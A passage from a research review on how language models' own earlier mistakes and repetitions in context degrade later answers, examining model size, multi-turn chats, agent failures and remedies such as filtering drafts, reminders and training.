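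Neither calculation includes the uncertainty from the choice of problems. If the effect of a draft had a standard deviation of 25 points across problems, the average over ten problems would have a 95% interval of about ±18 points.

The drops for the two Qwen3 models differ by two answers out of 160, and those for the two Nemotron models differ by three. Only the GPT-OSS pair differs substantially, by 19 answers. Qwen3 32B and both Nemotron models had also supplied drafts for this set, while the other models had not.

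All eight sets of problems together give a better picture. The next table counts the sets on which the larger model did better with one wrong draft, by each of the four measures:

| Pair | Higher accuracy with the draft | Smaller fall in points | Smaller relative fall | Smaller rise in error rate (as a ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Qwen3 8B and 32B | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
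| Nemotron 7B and 32B | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The larger model in each pair was always more accurate with a wrong draft in its context. Otherwise, only GPT-OSS shows a clear benefit from size, and Nemotron 32B usually lost more points than Nemotron 7B. Cheng and colleagues write that the drop is more severe for smaller models, but also that scale doesn't substantially alleviate it. The second statement fits these pairs better.

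The *Pigeonholing* tests don't show a consistent trend either. After ten wrong answers to a science question, the larger Qwen2.5 model repeated the injected answer more often than the smaller one, but the smaller Llama model repeated it more often than the larger one.

### GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro

One wrong draft barely changed the accuracy of two proprietary models on the AIME 2024 problems. GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1%, a difference of one answer in 160, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%. These results are little evidence about the effect of size, because the developers haven't disclosed how large the two models are and trained them differently from the open models.

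The test was also easier for them because the choice of problems and the wrong drafts both depended on three open models. A model that solves nearly every problem can easily replace a weaker model's wrong solution with its own.

However, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 91.1% to 84.8% on problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. Its error rate rose by a factor of 1.7, about the same as for GPT-OSS 120B on AIME 2024. The Gemini figures may be less reliable, because the paper lists the same AIME 2025 scores for Gemini 3 Pro as for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no draft, one draft and two drafts. One of the rows may contain a copying error.

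A fairer comparison would give each model problems that it solves about half the time, so that every model's accuracy could fall equally far. It would also choose each model's wrong drafts so that all the models accept them at the same rate.

### False claims in long answers

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that mistakes snowball faster in larger models. Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote long factual answers without reasoning first, and a Claude model checked each claim by searching the web. Chakrabarti then compared how often an unsupported claim followed another unsupported claim and how often it followed a supported one. The second row here is calculated from the other two:

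| | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported after a supported claim | 74% | 29% |
| Unsupported after an unsupported claim | about 80% | about 50% |
| Ratio | 1.08 | 1.71 |

The larger model was less likely than the smaller one to make a false claim in either situation. But the two situations differed more for the larger model, both as a ratio and in percentage points (about 21, compared with 6 for the smaller model).

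Errors can also cluster by topic, so this doesn't show that one false claim caused the next. The clustering may grow as models learn more. Suppose a small model is wrong about 80% of claims on one topic and 70% on another, while a larger one is wrong about 50% and 10%. Even if no claim influences the next, pooling the topics gives a ratio of 1.02 for the small model and 1.78 for the large one. Chakrabarti repeated the analysis using only answers that contained both kinds of claim, and the ratios stayed above 1. This restriction reduces the effect of topic but doesn't remove it, since some of those answers are still about harder topics than others.

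Chakrabarti also adjusted the models' token probabilities after a first false claim, using a stronger model's predictions. This cut later false claims by 35% to 74% across six models. The method keeps the average disagreement between the two models fixed, but it still uses the stronger model's predictions for each possible token. Replacing the false claim with a true one would more directly test how much harm the false claim does.

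The paper's most striking figure, that Qwen3 32B's answers deteriorate 39 times as much from start to end as Qwen3 1.7B's, also depends on the measure. In biographies, about 90% of the 1.7B model's claims were unsupported at the start, and that rate rose by 5.8% of its starting value. The 32B model's rate started at about 14% and rose by 230%. A rate that starts at 90% can't rise by more than 11% of its starting value, because it can't exceed 100%. By the end of an answer, the smaller model still made unsupported claims about twice as often, at roughly 95% compared with 45%.

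### Known falsehoods and new patterns

Larger models may be less affected by errors when they have already learned the right answer. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) put a false statement such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" before a prompt for the same fact. They measured how much this raised the wrong answer's logit, which is the model's score for a token before it converts scores into probabilities. In the Cerebras-GPT family, the increase fell from 9.69 in the smallest model (111 million parameters) to 2.30 in the largest (13 billion).

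When the researchers instead put a random word such as "Calculator" before the prompt, the increase in that word's logit rose with model size, from 0.82 in the smallest model to 1.97 in the largest. These increases multiply the word's probability, relative to that of a token whose logit doesn't change, by about 2.3 and 7. The second model family they tested, Pythia, showed the same two trends.

The larger models were therefore better at rejecting a known falsehood but more inclined to copy text for no reason. Being able to reject known falsehoods may be of little use in the running-total task, because the numbers are new in every run and nothing a model learned in training contradicts a wrong total.

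A larger model may still follow several consistent examples in its context when they contradict familiar facts. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models worked examples of a false scientific rule, then asked a question that the false and real rules answer differently. Among responses that matched either rule, the share that matched the real one fell slightly with size in Qwen3 models without assistant training, from 27.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 24.1% at 14 billion. Over the same range, the models' accuracy on ordinary in-context learning tasks rose from 44.9% to 72.3%.

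Newer frontier models also often followed the false rule. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real answer in 55.1% of these cases, Kimi K3 in 44.8% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 13.6%. But the prompts only hinted that the rule was, for example, someone's personal theory, so a model might reasonably have thought the user wanted it to apply the rule. The examples also weren't the model's own mistakes. In Sun and colleagues' coding tests, where the task was clearer, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were among the models that did worse when similar code in the project was insecure.

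### Repetition loops

Larger models generally loop less often, at least within a family. *Repetitions are not all alike* reports that repetition is more common in smaller and less extensively trained models. The small Pythia-70M fell into a loop on 98.9% of ordinary text passages. Pipis and colleagues found that the largest R1-Distill-Qwen model looped half as often on AIME problems as the smallest.

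Duan and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant correlation between looping and model size on their own problems. They compared models across several families and kinds of training, which could hide a trend within each family. The type of problem may also matter. Harder problems usually cause more loops, and AIME problems are easier for larger models, so size may reduce looping there. Size may help less with long division, which is equally repetitive for a model of any size.

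As with errors, a low looping rate could mean either that fewer loops start or that each repetition has less effect on the next. The second seems less likely, because the probability of repeated random tokens had a lower ceiling in Xu and colleagues' small model than in Yan and colleagues' larger ones. Kukreja and colleagues' random-word result also suggests this. So larger models may start fewer loops but reinforce a repeated phrase more strongly once it is in the context. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), earlier research on the causes of repetition had not measured how much model size contributes.

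## How much does the effect matter in real conversations and agent runs?

In ordinary use, nobody deliberately puts mistakes into a model's context, so how much self-conditioning matters depends on how often the model's earlier text contains a mistake that is relevant to its next answer, and how much harm that mistake does. Researchers have studied both in chat logs, simulated conversations and failed agent runs, but few of their measurements separate self-conditioning from other causes of failure.

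### Real chats with shorter histories

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took conversations from WildChat and ShareLM, two public collections of chats between people and language models. From the second user message onwards, they had a model write one answer with the full history and others with reduced histories. They tested GPT-5.2 and three smaller open thinking models. GPT-5 then compared the answers and picked the better one or declared a tie, once for quality and once for staying on topic. The researchers show the win rates only in graphs, but they describe the direction of each result:

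| What the model read besides the latest message | Result compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| The user's earlier messages and a one-sentence summary of each answer | Often better |
| Only the previous message and its answer | Often about as good |
| Only the user's earlier messages | Slightly lower quality, about equally on topic |
| Nothing | Much worse |

The first two kinds of history used about an eighth as much context as the full history. They did so well partly because 36.4% of the users' messages could be answered without any history. People often use one chat for several loosely related questions.

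We can't tell from these results how often errors spread. Suppose that removing the earlier answers makes 10 out of 100 new answers worse, because they depended on information in the earlier ones, and 10 better, because the earlier ones contained a mistake. The judge would find no overall difference, just as it would if only 1 got worse and 1 got better. The main test kept the answers from the original chats, so a model other than the one being tested had usually written them. When Huang and colleagues fed each model's own answers back to it, keeping only the user's messages often worked about as well as keeping everything.

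They also looked for cases where material spread from one answer to the next. In one chat, the user asked for a program using UMAP, a method for displaying complex data on a simple map, and later asked for one using a different method, t-SNE. With the earlier program in its context, the model carried over the Jaccard metric, a way of measuring the distance between items, which introduced a bug. Without the earlier answer, the model wrote a correct program.

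The Jaccard setting doesn't seem to have been a mistake in the first program, so here the model copied something that no longer fit, rather than making a new error because of an earlier one. Huang and colleagues call both "context pollution". They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check for it in 729 answers that GPT-5.2 had written in 150 WildChat conversations, and it flagged 104 answers (14.3%) from 59 conversations (39.3%). The most common type, with 39 cases, was following an earlier answer instead of the user's new instruction. Another 30 answers wrongly reused code, and 27 repeated a false claim.

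Only the last group clearly involves an earlier error, and it makes up 3.7% of all answers. If all the reused code had also been faulty, the share would be 7.8%. Most of these errors were carried over or copied, so they aren't evidence that the model became more likely to make new ones.

The researchers then replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge no longer found pollution in any of the 96 answers from the three most common types. This result isn't very surprising, because a model can't repeat a false claim that is no longer in its context. Replacing only the false claim with a true one would have shown whether the rest of the answer also improved.

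### Answering too early and failing to recover

Users often leave out details and add them later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) simulated this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one example, the user first asks how long Jay will take to get ready for a snowball fight. The user later adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 and that two melt every 15 minutes. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the user had no pieces left to reveal.

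When models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, their performance was on average 39% lower than when they received it all in one message. This average covers 15 models and six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases, solving school mathematics problems and summarising documents. Putting all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list lowered performance by only about 5%, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main problem. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, performance fell even when the researchers split the instruction into just two pieces. The two thinking models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others, unlike the Qwen3 thinking models in the running-total task.

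Laban and Hayashi describe the drop mainly as a loss of reliability. They ran each instruction ten times and defined two measures:

- Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores.
- Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile.

When the instructions came in pieces, aptitude fell by an average of 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. But on four of the six tasks, every score is either 0 or 100. If a model went from succeeding on an instruction in all ten runs to succeeding in only four, its aptitude would stay at 100 and its unreliability would rise from 0 to 100. We therefore can't tell from these measures whether conversations went wrong early and never recovered, or whether the model was just more likely to fail at the last step.

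Two failures could explain the drop. The model may answer before it has all the details, so it has to guess. Its first guess can't result from self-conditioning, because the context contains no earlier mistake. The model may also keep relying on its guess after the user supplies the missing detail, and only this second failure depends on the model's own earlier errors.

On the code and mathematics tasks, the models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Models that answered early scored lower even though they had more chances to get the answer right, so their early attempts may well have interfered with later ones. However, the researchers didn't control when the models answered, and the problems the models answered early may have differed from those they answered late. Laban and Hayashi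 write that every model did better with a later first attempt, but three of the 15 scored lower in the last fifth than in the fourth, by margins ranging from slight to clear.

On the code, database and summary tasks, models' answers also grew longer on average with each attempt, starting at about the length of an answer to the complete instruction. The researchers suggest that models keep their earlier assumptions and add to them. Conversations ended at the first correct answer, so later attempts came from harder problems, which could explain some of the growth. This is less likely to explain the growth in the summaries, because the models rewrote those at every turn.

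A further experiment comes closer to isolating the failure to recover. At the end of the conversation, the user repeated all the pieces in a single message and the model got one more attempt. These are the average scores on four tasks:

| Model | All pieces in one message | Pieces spread over turns | Spread over turns, then repeated together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.4% | 50.4% | 66.5% |
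| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 59.1% | 76.6% |

Repeating all the information in the last message closed about half of the gap. Missing or scattered information can't explain the remaining 14 to 18 percentage points, so the earlier conversation must have caused the rest of the drop, most likely through the model's own answers, since a few short messages add little length. The figures may understate this harm, because the models in the last column had several earlier chances to succeed.

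### Taking out the model's own replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the same kind of conversation to test directly how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They ran conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They then kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write only the final answer again.

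The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the replies therefore closed about a seventh of the average gap between complete and split instructions, which was about 0.186. In a subset of 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" to match each reply's original length gave almost the same gain as using it once (0.068 and 0.069), so the shorter context doesn't explain the improvement.

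The small average hides large effects in both directions. Removing the replies raised the score by 0.223 on a task that involved calling software functions and lowered it by 0.133 on writing code, perhaps because the models lost useful drafts. Scores rose for four of the models but fell by 0.149 for DeepSeek V3.2. On the four tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, the results changed as follows:

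| Original result | Conversations | Result changed after removing the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 595 | 303 became right (50.9%) |
| Right | 1,329 | 195 became wrong (14.7%) |

The net gain is 108 conversations out of 1,924, or 5.6 percentage points. The 50.9% can't be read as the share of failures that the model's own replies caused, because some failed conversations would succeed on a second attempt with the same history. Rerunning them unchanged would show how many. The replacement may also do some harm, because after several identical replies, the repetition effect described earlier could lead a model to write "Acknowledged" again instead of answering. Li and colleagues note that the filler forms a very regular pattern, but they don't separate its effect from that of removing the replies.

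In 237 conversations where the model had done clearly worse with the split instruction, they also changed one reply at a time and let the model rewrite all the replies after it. At least one change helped in 63.7% of these conversations, and on the tasks with right or wrong answers, at least one change turned failure into success in 48.4%. But they tried about six changes per conversation. Even if the changes made no difference and each rerun had a 10% chance of succeeding, about 47% of conversations would show at least one success.

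Chance affected the results even though the researchers set the temperature to 0. When they repeated 60 of the changes with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect (better, worse or none) in all three runs. Removing a recent reply was about as likely to help as removing an old one, which suggests that a reply's content matters more than how recently the model wrote it.

Most of the gap therefore remained when the replies were removed but the user's information was still spread over several messages. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fits this result, because it attributes the drop to a mismatch between what the user means and how the model interprets it. On that view, the model often misreads an incomplete request, which can happen without any earlier mistake. But this explanation doesn't easily account for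 why GPT-4o still did worse after the user had repeated every detail, unless the earlier turns also changed how the model read the final message.

All these figures come from simulated conversations, each about a single problem. Laban and Hayashi think their simulation underestimates the loss in real use, because the simulated user always supplies every detail eventually. Huang and colleagues object that the simulation leaves out changes of topic and standalone messages, which are common in real chats and make earlier mistakes less likely to matter.

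### Failed agent runs

For agents, the most direct estimate comes from Sinha and colleagues. They read through annotated failures on three benchmarks and judged how many resembled self-conditioning:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Failures that resemble self-conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers questions that require web searches and other tools | about 20% |
| ALFWorld | Carries out household tasks in a simulated home described in text | about 48% |
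| WebShop | Finds and buys products in a simulated online shop | about 33% |

The annotations come from *AgentDebug*, which introduced a collection of failed runs with labeled errors. Sinha and colleagues searched the annotations by hand for agents that repeated earlier mistakes until the run failed. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. In an ALFWorld run, the agent's notes to itself left out which objects it had visited and what it had found there. According to the annotation, these omissions "set a precedent" for all its later notes.

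These percentages are shares of failed runs. If an agent failed 30% of its ALFWorld tasks, failures of this kind would make up about 14% of all runs. More importantly, the collection contains no successful runs for comparison. If 40% of successful runs also contained repeated mistakes, finding them in 48% of failed runs would do little to explain why those runs failed.

The labels also include claims about causes. One is for a plan that is too long or illogical "because of prior errors", and another is for an agent that misjudges its progress based on its own earlier output. As in other studies of finished runs, the annotators couldn't check whether those claims were true. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether a step is correct is subjective on these tasks, and give this as a reason for using the running-total task instead.

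AgentDebug also tested giving agents feedback on the error at the root of a failure, which raised task success by 26% in relative terms (for example, from 40% to about 50%). Correcting early errors can therefore be worthwhile. But the feedback also tells the agent what to do differently, so it could help even if the error in the history had no effect on later steps.

### Mistakes that follow other mistakes

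*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classifies 6,967 mistakes in agent runs, separating original faults from mistakes that followed from earlier ones. Mistakes in carrying out actions made up 45.1% of the total. Of these, 35% were original faults and 65% followed from an earlier mistake. Among mistakes in planning and strategy, 46% were original faults.

The second group can include carried errors, such as a wrong result from correctly analysing the wrong file, so we can't conclude that most mistakes come from self-conditioning. The classification also has a category for repeating a failed action without any meaningful change, which is closer to a copied error. The example of accumulating errors in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) is of this kind. An agent clicks on something, fails, and repeats the same click over several steps.

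An agent may repeat a failed click for reasons other than its history. If the page looks the same and the agent can't find another way forward, it might choose the same click even with no history, much as Pipis and colleagues' small trained model kept turning back at the fork.

An agent can also become more committed to a wrong answer as a run goes on. *AgentGym2* (2026) describes a search agent that relied on its memory instead of checking. After several rounds, it concluded that its original wrong answer met all the conditions in the question. This resembles the false claims GPT-4 made in defence of a wrong "yes" or "no", but it is a single case chosen to illustrate a type of failure.

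### Changing what an agent reads

Stronger evidence requires changing the agent's context and rerunning the agent. *Sentry* (2026) studies agents that turn past failures into written lessons and keep them in context during later tasks. For ACE, one system of this kind, removing some of the lessons improved performance on WebShop and on a set of web-browsing tasks. On average, the lessons hurt more when the failure they warned about was absent than they helped when it occurred.

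A lesson that is correct in one task can have this effect in another. In one WebShop task, the message "page unchanged" meant that the agent was stuck, but in another it appeared after the agent had correctly selected an option. A warning based on the first case would mislead the agent in the second. Because these lessons describe mistakes rather than reproduce them, the result is evidence that notes about past failures can be harmful, but not that agents imitate the failures.

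Other researchers have changed part of an agent's run and then rerun the agent from the middle of the task. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list several such methods, including DoVer and Causal Agent Replay, but point out that none reports measuring whether a restored run behaves like the original.

Pakhomov and colleagues restored the situations exactly in their grid experiment and found that pointing out a mistake helped the next model, while hiding it did harm. So what an agent reads about even one mistake can affect its later work.

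## What reduces the effect?

The simplest remedy is to delete the mistake from the context, because the model can't condition on text that is no longer there. But the program that manages the context usually can't identify which answers are wrong, and an old answer may contain both a mistake and information that the model still needs. Other remedies keep the history. They include adding the correct information to it, prompting the model to check its earlier answers, and training the model to recover from mistakes. Remedies for repetition loops mostly change how each token is chosen.

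### Shortening the history

Sinha and colleagues tried a sliding window on the running-total task, so that Gemma 3 12B could read only the most recent turns. The smaller the window, the longer the model stayed accurate. The removed turns contained nothing it needed, because the next total depends only on the dictionary, the new word and the last total.

The researchers conclude that the window reduces self-conditioning, but a smaller window also shortens the context. Hiding errors can't delay a run's first mistake, so any such delay must come from the shorter context. Comparing long and short windows that contain only correct totals would show how much of the gain comes from length alone. A window also can't fix carried errors, because even the smallest one must include the last total.

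With a 50-turn window, a model doing Serval's ledger task could still continue the count, because that requires only its previous answer. But the task also requires it to recognise records it first saw up to 300 steps earlier, and it couldn't recognise those from 150 or 300 steps before.

Real chats also vary in whether the model's earlier replies are necessary for answering the next message. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a user asks for references and then writes that "the second one is not working". The model can't tell which reference the user means without its own earlier answer. In another chat, the user pastes in a passage and keeps asking about it, so answering requires the user's first message but none of the model's replies.

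Replacing each earlier answer with a one-sentence summary is a compromise, and in these chats it often led to better answers than keeping the full history. The model being tested wrote the summaries, which requires an extra call for every answer. New answers were also about 25% shorter with summaries, because the models repeated less of what they had already written. But if the main claim of an answer is false, an accurate summary will repeat the mistake. In the running-total task, where each answer is a single number, the summary would just be that number.

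Huang and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide, for each new message, whether GPT-5.2 should see its earlier answers. The classifier estimates the probability that the full history would lead to a better answer, using features such as the type of request, the length of the history and the content of the messages. The program then subtracts a penalty for length:

score = P(full history gives the better answer) − λ × (length of earlier answers / average length)

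The program keeps the earlier answers if the score reaches a set threshold. For example, if the probability is 40%, the earlier answers are twice the average length and λ is 0.1, the score is 0.4 − (0.1 × 2) = 0.2. With a threshold of 0.25, the program would leave the earlier answers out.

This method kept over 99% of the performance of always including the full history while using 87% as many tokens, which is a small saving. The classifier learned to predict when the history helps, not to detect mistakes, so it can keep earlier answers that are useful but contain errors.

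Text that replaces an old answer also becomes part of the context. When Huang and colleagues replaced the old answers with unrelated text, GPT-5.2 apologised in one case for having written "unrelated garbage text". Sinha and colleagues found that removing the written reasoning from earlier turns made Gemma 3 models stop reasoning in later ones, even though the instructions still asked for it.

### Rewriting or filtering a wrong draft

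Cheng and colleagues tested two ways of cleaning up a wrong draft instead of deleting it. In the rewriting method, the model corrects the draft and then solves the problem with the corrected version in its context. In the filtering method, the model writes a plan for the problem without seeing the draft. It then picks the steps of the draft that are correct and fit the plan, and solves the problem with only those steps in its context.

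These are the results on 132 difficult science questions:

| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Rewritten draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58.2% | 38.2% | 46.9% | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 43.7% |
| Nemotron 32B | 66.8% | 39.4% | 48.2% | 68.5% |
| Nemotron 7B | 51.6% | 27.5% | 35.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.6% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.8% | 18.8% | 25.2% | 45.3% |

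Filtering recovered most or all of the lost accuracy, while rewriting recovered much less. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because the draft's mistakes also influence the model while it is rewriting, whereas in filtering it has already made its own plan. However, on problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, rewriting led to higher accuracy than filtering for four of the six models. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen3 32B scored 39% with filtering, compared with 71% without a draft.

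Both methods at least double the computation needed for an answer, and deleting the draft would often have worked as well. The "no draft" column shows the accuracy a model reaches in a single call when it never sees the draft. Filtering was more accurate than this for three of the six models on the science questions, but it took three calls. A vote among three independent attempts might have improved accuracy as much.

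In practice, nobody knows in advance that a draft is wrong, and a correct draft usually helps. Let q be the chance that a draft is correct. Keeping it is better than deleting it if

q × (accuracy with a correct draft) + (1 − q) × (accuracy with a wrong draft) > accuracy with no draft

On the Game of 24, GPT-OSS 20B solved 78% of the puzzles with no draft and 42% with a wrong one. Assuming it would solve 95% with a correct draft, keeping drafts would beat deleting them only if more than (78 − 42) / (95 − 42), or about 68%, of them were correct. This treats all puzzles as equally hard, although drafts are more likely to be wrong on hard ones. Filtering might do better than keeping or deleting everything, but these tests used only wrong drafts, so they don't show how much accuracy the filter would lose on correct ones.

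### Supplying the correct state

Deleting a mistake doesn't give the model the correct information. When Pakhomov and colleagues left a wrong entry in an agent's grid, a note pointing out the error worked better than a history that hid it. The ledger study tested a similar approach by giving the model the correct count at every step.

Serval used the harder version of the task, in which irrelevant text before every message makes Qwen3-8B lose count. Just before the current message, a program added the line "last valid counter = N", with the correct number in place of N. Each condition used the same 20 sequences of 200 steps:

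| Added to the irrelevant text | Runs with a wrong count | Answers with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| The correct count, at every step | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Neutral text of the same length, at every step | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| The correct count, once, after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |

The reminder added only about 16 tokens to a prompt of more than 6,600 at step 100. The extra length can't explain the improvement, because neutral text of the same length didn't help. With only 20 runs, though, the true share of runs with an error could be as high as 17%.

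A single reminder was much less reliable. It had no visible effect in five runs, and in another five the count recovered and then went wrong again. The count stayed correct until the end in only four runs. In the remaining run, the reminder came too late to tell whether it helped.

The reminder came from an oracle, a source that is always right. Serval's program could easily get the true count by counting the messages. In the running-total task, a program would have to look up and add the numbers itself, which would make the model unnecessary. The method therefore suits work in which ordinary software can keep part of the record, such as which files an agent has changed, while the model does the rest.

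Serval's result also isn't direct evidence about self-conditioning. The model lost count only when the irrelevant text was present, so the reminder solved a problem that text had caused. The reminder prevented carried errors, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would make a model with many old mistakes in its context less likely to make new ones.

Adding true information can even do harm. In another test, before each message, Serval listed all the record codes the model had already seen. On one machine, this cut errors on repeated records to 23% of their earlier rate, but the model lost count in all 20 runs. A list of made-up codes in the same format disrupted the count about as often as the real list, so its content may not have been the problem. When Serval instead repeated the task's rules before every message, all eight runs on that machine had an error on repeated records within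 the first 25 steps.

### Asking the model to check its work

If no outside program can supply the correct state, the model might recover it by checking its own answers. Sinha and colleagues told models to check the previous total at every turn, re-add all the numbers if necessary, and only then process the new word.

When Gemma 3 models that reasoned in writing checked their work, they were more accurate in the early turns. But checking made their answers longer, which filled the context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Checking made almost no difference for the Qwen3 thinking models, which had already shown little self-conditioning. They often failed to check correctly, sometimes because they made arithmetic mistakes while recalculating.

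A full recalculation has many chances to go wrong. A model that re-adds everything at each of 100 turns does 5,050 additions instead of 100. If it gets 99.9% of additions right, the recalculation at turn 100 has about a 10% chance of a mistake, compared with 0.1% for a single addition. Recalculating everything is therefore worthwhile only when the last total is quite likely to be wrong.

Even a check that catches every wrong draft may not remove the draft's effect. When Cheng and colleagues told models that a draft was wrong, Nemotron 32B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems rose from 67.5% to 76.9%, still below its 83.8% without a draft. GPT-OSS 120B's accuracy fell from 43.8% to 25.0% after the warning.

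The same two model families differed when the models found the mistake themselves. When Nemotron 7B correctly rejected the draft, 76.0% of its answers were right, compared with 67.5% when it had no draft. For GPT-OSS 20B, the figures were 28.5% and 51.9%. This comparison favours the answers with drafts, because it leaves out cases where the model failed to notice the mistake. GPT-OSS 20B still did far worse with a draft than without one, so recognising an error and recovering from it seem to be partly separate skills.

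### Training models to start again

Cheng and colleagues therefore trained GPT-OSS 20B to start over after rejecting a draft. They used 40,000 mathematics problems paired with wrong drafts and 40,000 paired with correct ones. For each wrong draft, they took a check in which the model ended by rejecting the draft, and added a solution the model had written without seeing any draft. For each correct draft, they followed a successful check with a short text that reused the draft's answer. They then trained the model to predict these combined texts token by token.

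The training raised accuracy after a wrong draft on all four sets of competition problems, but mostly by a small amount:

| Problems | No draft, before training | Wrong draft, before training | Wrong draft, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 40.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |
| Harvard–MIT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% | 19.2% |
| Harvard–MIT 2025 | 58.6% | 21.2% | 27.8% |

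On AIME 2024, the training closed about two thirds of the gap, but that set has only ten problems. On the other three sets, it closed between 6% and 22% of the gap. The trained model also did worse than before when the draft was correct.

The wrong draft stays in the context while the trained model writes its new solution, which may be why so much of the loss remained. A program could imitate the intended behaviour without any training by opening a new context that contains only the problem whenever the model rejects a draft. The model would then return to its clean-slate accuracy on those problems. But this would discard correct drafts that the model rejected by mistake, and it wouldn't help with wrong drafts that the model accepted.

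### Training with inserted errors

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for getting the right answer despite earlier mistakes in the conversation. *Pigeonholing* put wrong answers into the training conversations of three small models and rewarded only correct final answers. For comparison, it trained the same models without the inserted errors. It used one set of science questions and one of social reasoning questions, then tested the models on those sets and on similar ones they hadn't trained on.

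These are the average accuracies with three wrong answers in the model's earlier turns:

| Model | Logic and science, ordinary training | Logic and science, with inserted errors | Social reasoning, ordinary training | Social reasoning, with inserted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 28.8% | 46.4% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39.5% | 42.8% | 46.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.6% | 58.4% | 47.3% | 65.2% |

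The reported gain over ordinary training was 43% for errors in the model's own turns and 60% for errors from the user. Averaging the scores in the paper's table gives the same 60%, but about 38% instead of 43%. The gains were largest in social reasoning, and Qwen3 4B didn't improve on logic and science.

Part of the 60% average gain comes from one case in which ordinary training lowered the score. Qwen2.5 3B was tested on the science questions used for training, with a wrong suggestion from the user. It scored 71.6% before any training, 14.4% after ordinary training and 91.5% after training with errors. If ordinary training had left the score at 71.6%, the average gain would have been about 46%.

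The models may also have learned to avoid the answer already in the conversation. If that answer is always wrong in training, avoiding it raises a model's score without making it better at the questions. After training, Gemma 2 2B scored 33.8% on the graduate-level science questions with three wrong answers in its context, whereas before training it scored 13.6% with no wrong answers there. Guessing among the three options that weren't already in the context would give 33%. Putting correct answers in the context would show whether the trained models avoid those too.

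The gains didn't reliably carry over to the models' own mistakes when they answered the same question several times in a row. The researchers point out that a model in this situation may not know how to solve the problem. Training with errors can't supply that missing ability, though it can protect one the model already has.

### Stopping repetition loops

Loops are less common with random sampling than with greedy decoding, but most programs restrict which tokens can be sampled so that the output is rarely nonsense. Top-p sampling, for example, draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

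Qwen3's developers warn against greedy decoding in thinking mode because it can cause endless repetition. They recommend a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 with thinking on, and a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8 with it off. Sinha and colleagues used these settings. But sampling seems to do little to reduce errors, since accuracy on the running-total task followed similar trends at a temperature of 0.

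A repetition penalty acts on the loop more directly. Before the program turns the model's scores (logits) into probabilities, it lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. The usual version divides positive scores by a fixed number and multiplies negative ones by it. Suppose a model has just finished a repeated sentence, and three tokens could come next. Only "The", which would start the sentence again, has appeared before:

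| Next token | Score | Probability, no penalty | Probability, penalty 1.2 | Probability, penalty 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 4.0 | 66.5% | 50.5% | 34.4% |
| It | 3.0 | 24.5% | 36.2% | 48.0% |
| However | 2.0 | 9.0% | 13.3% | 17.6% |

With a penalty of 1.2, the score of "The" falls to 4.0 / 1.2 = 3.33, which is still the highest, so greedy decoding would continue the loop. With a penalty of 1.5, the score falls to 2.67 and greedy decoding would choose "It". A penalty works best early in a loop, because earlier copies can raise the score of the repeated word. If they had already raised the score of "The" to 8.0, even a penalty of 1.5 would leave it at 5.33, far above the alternatives.

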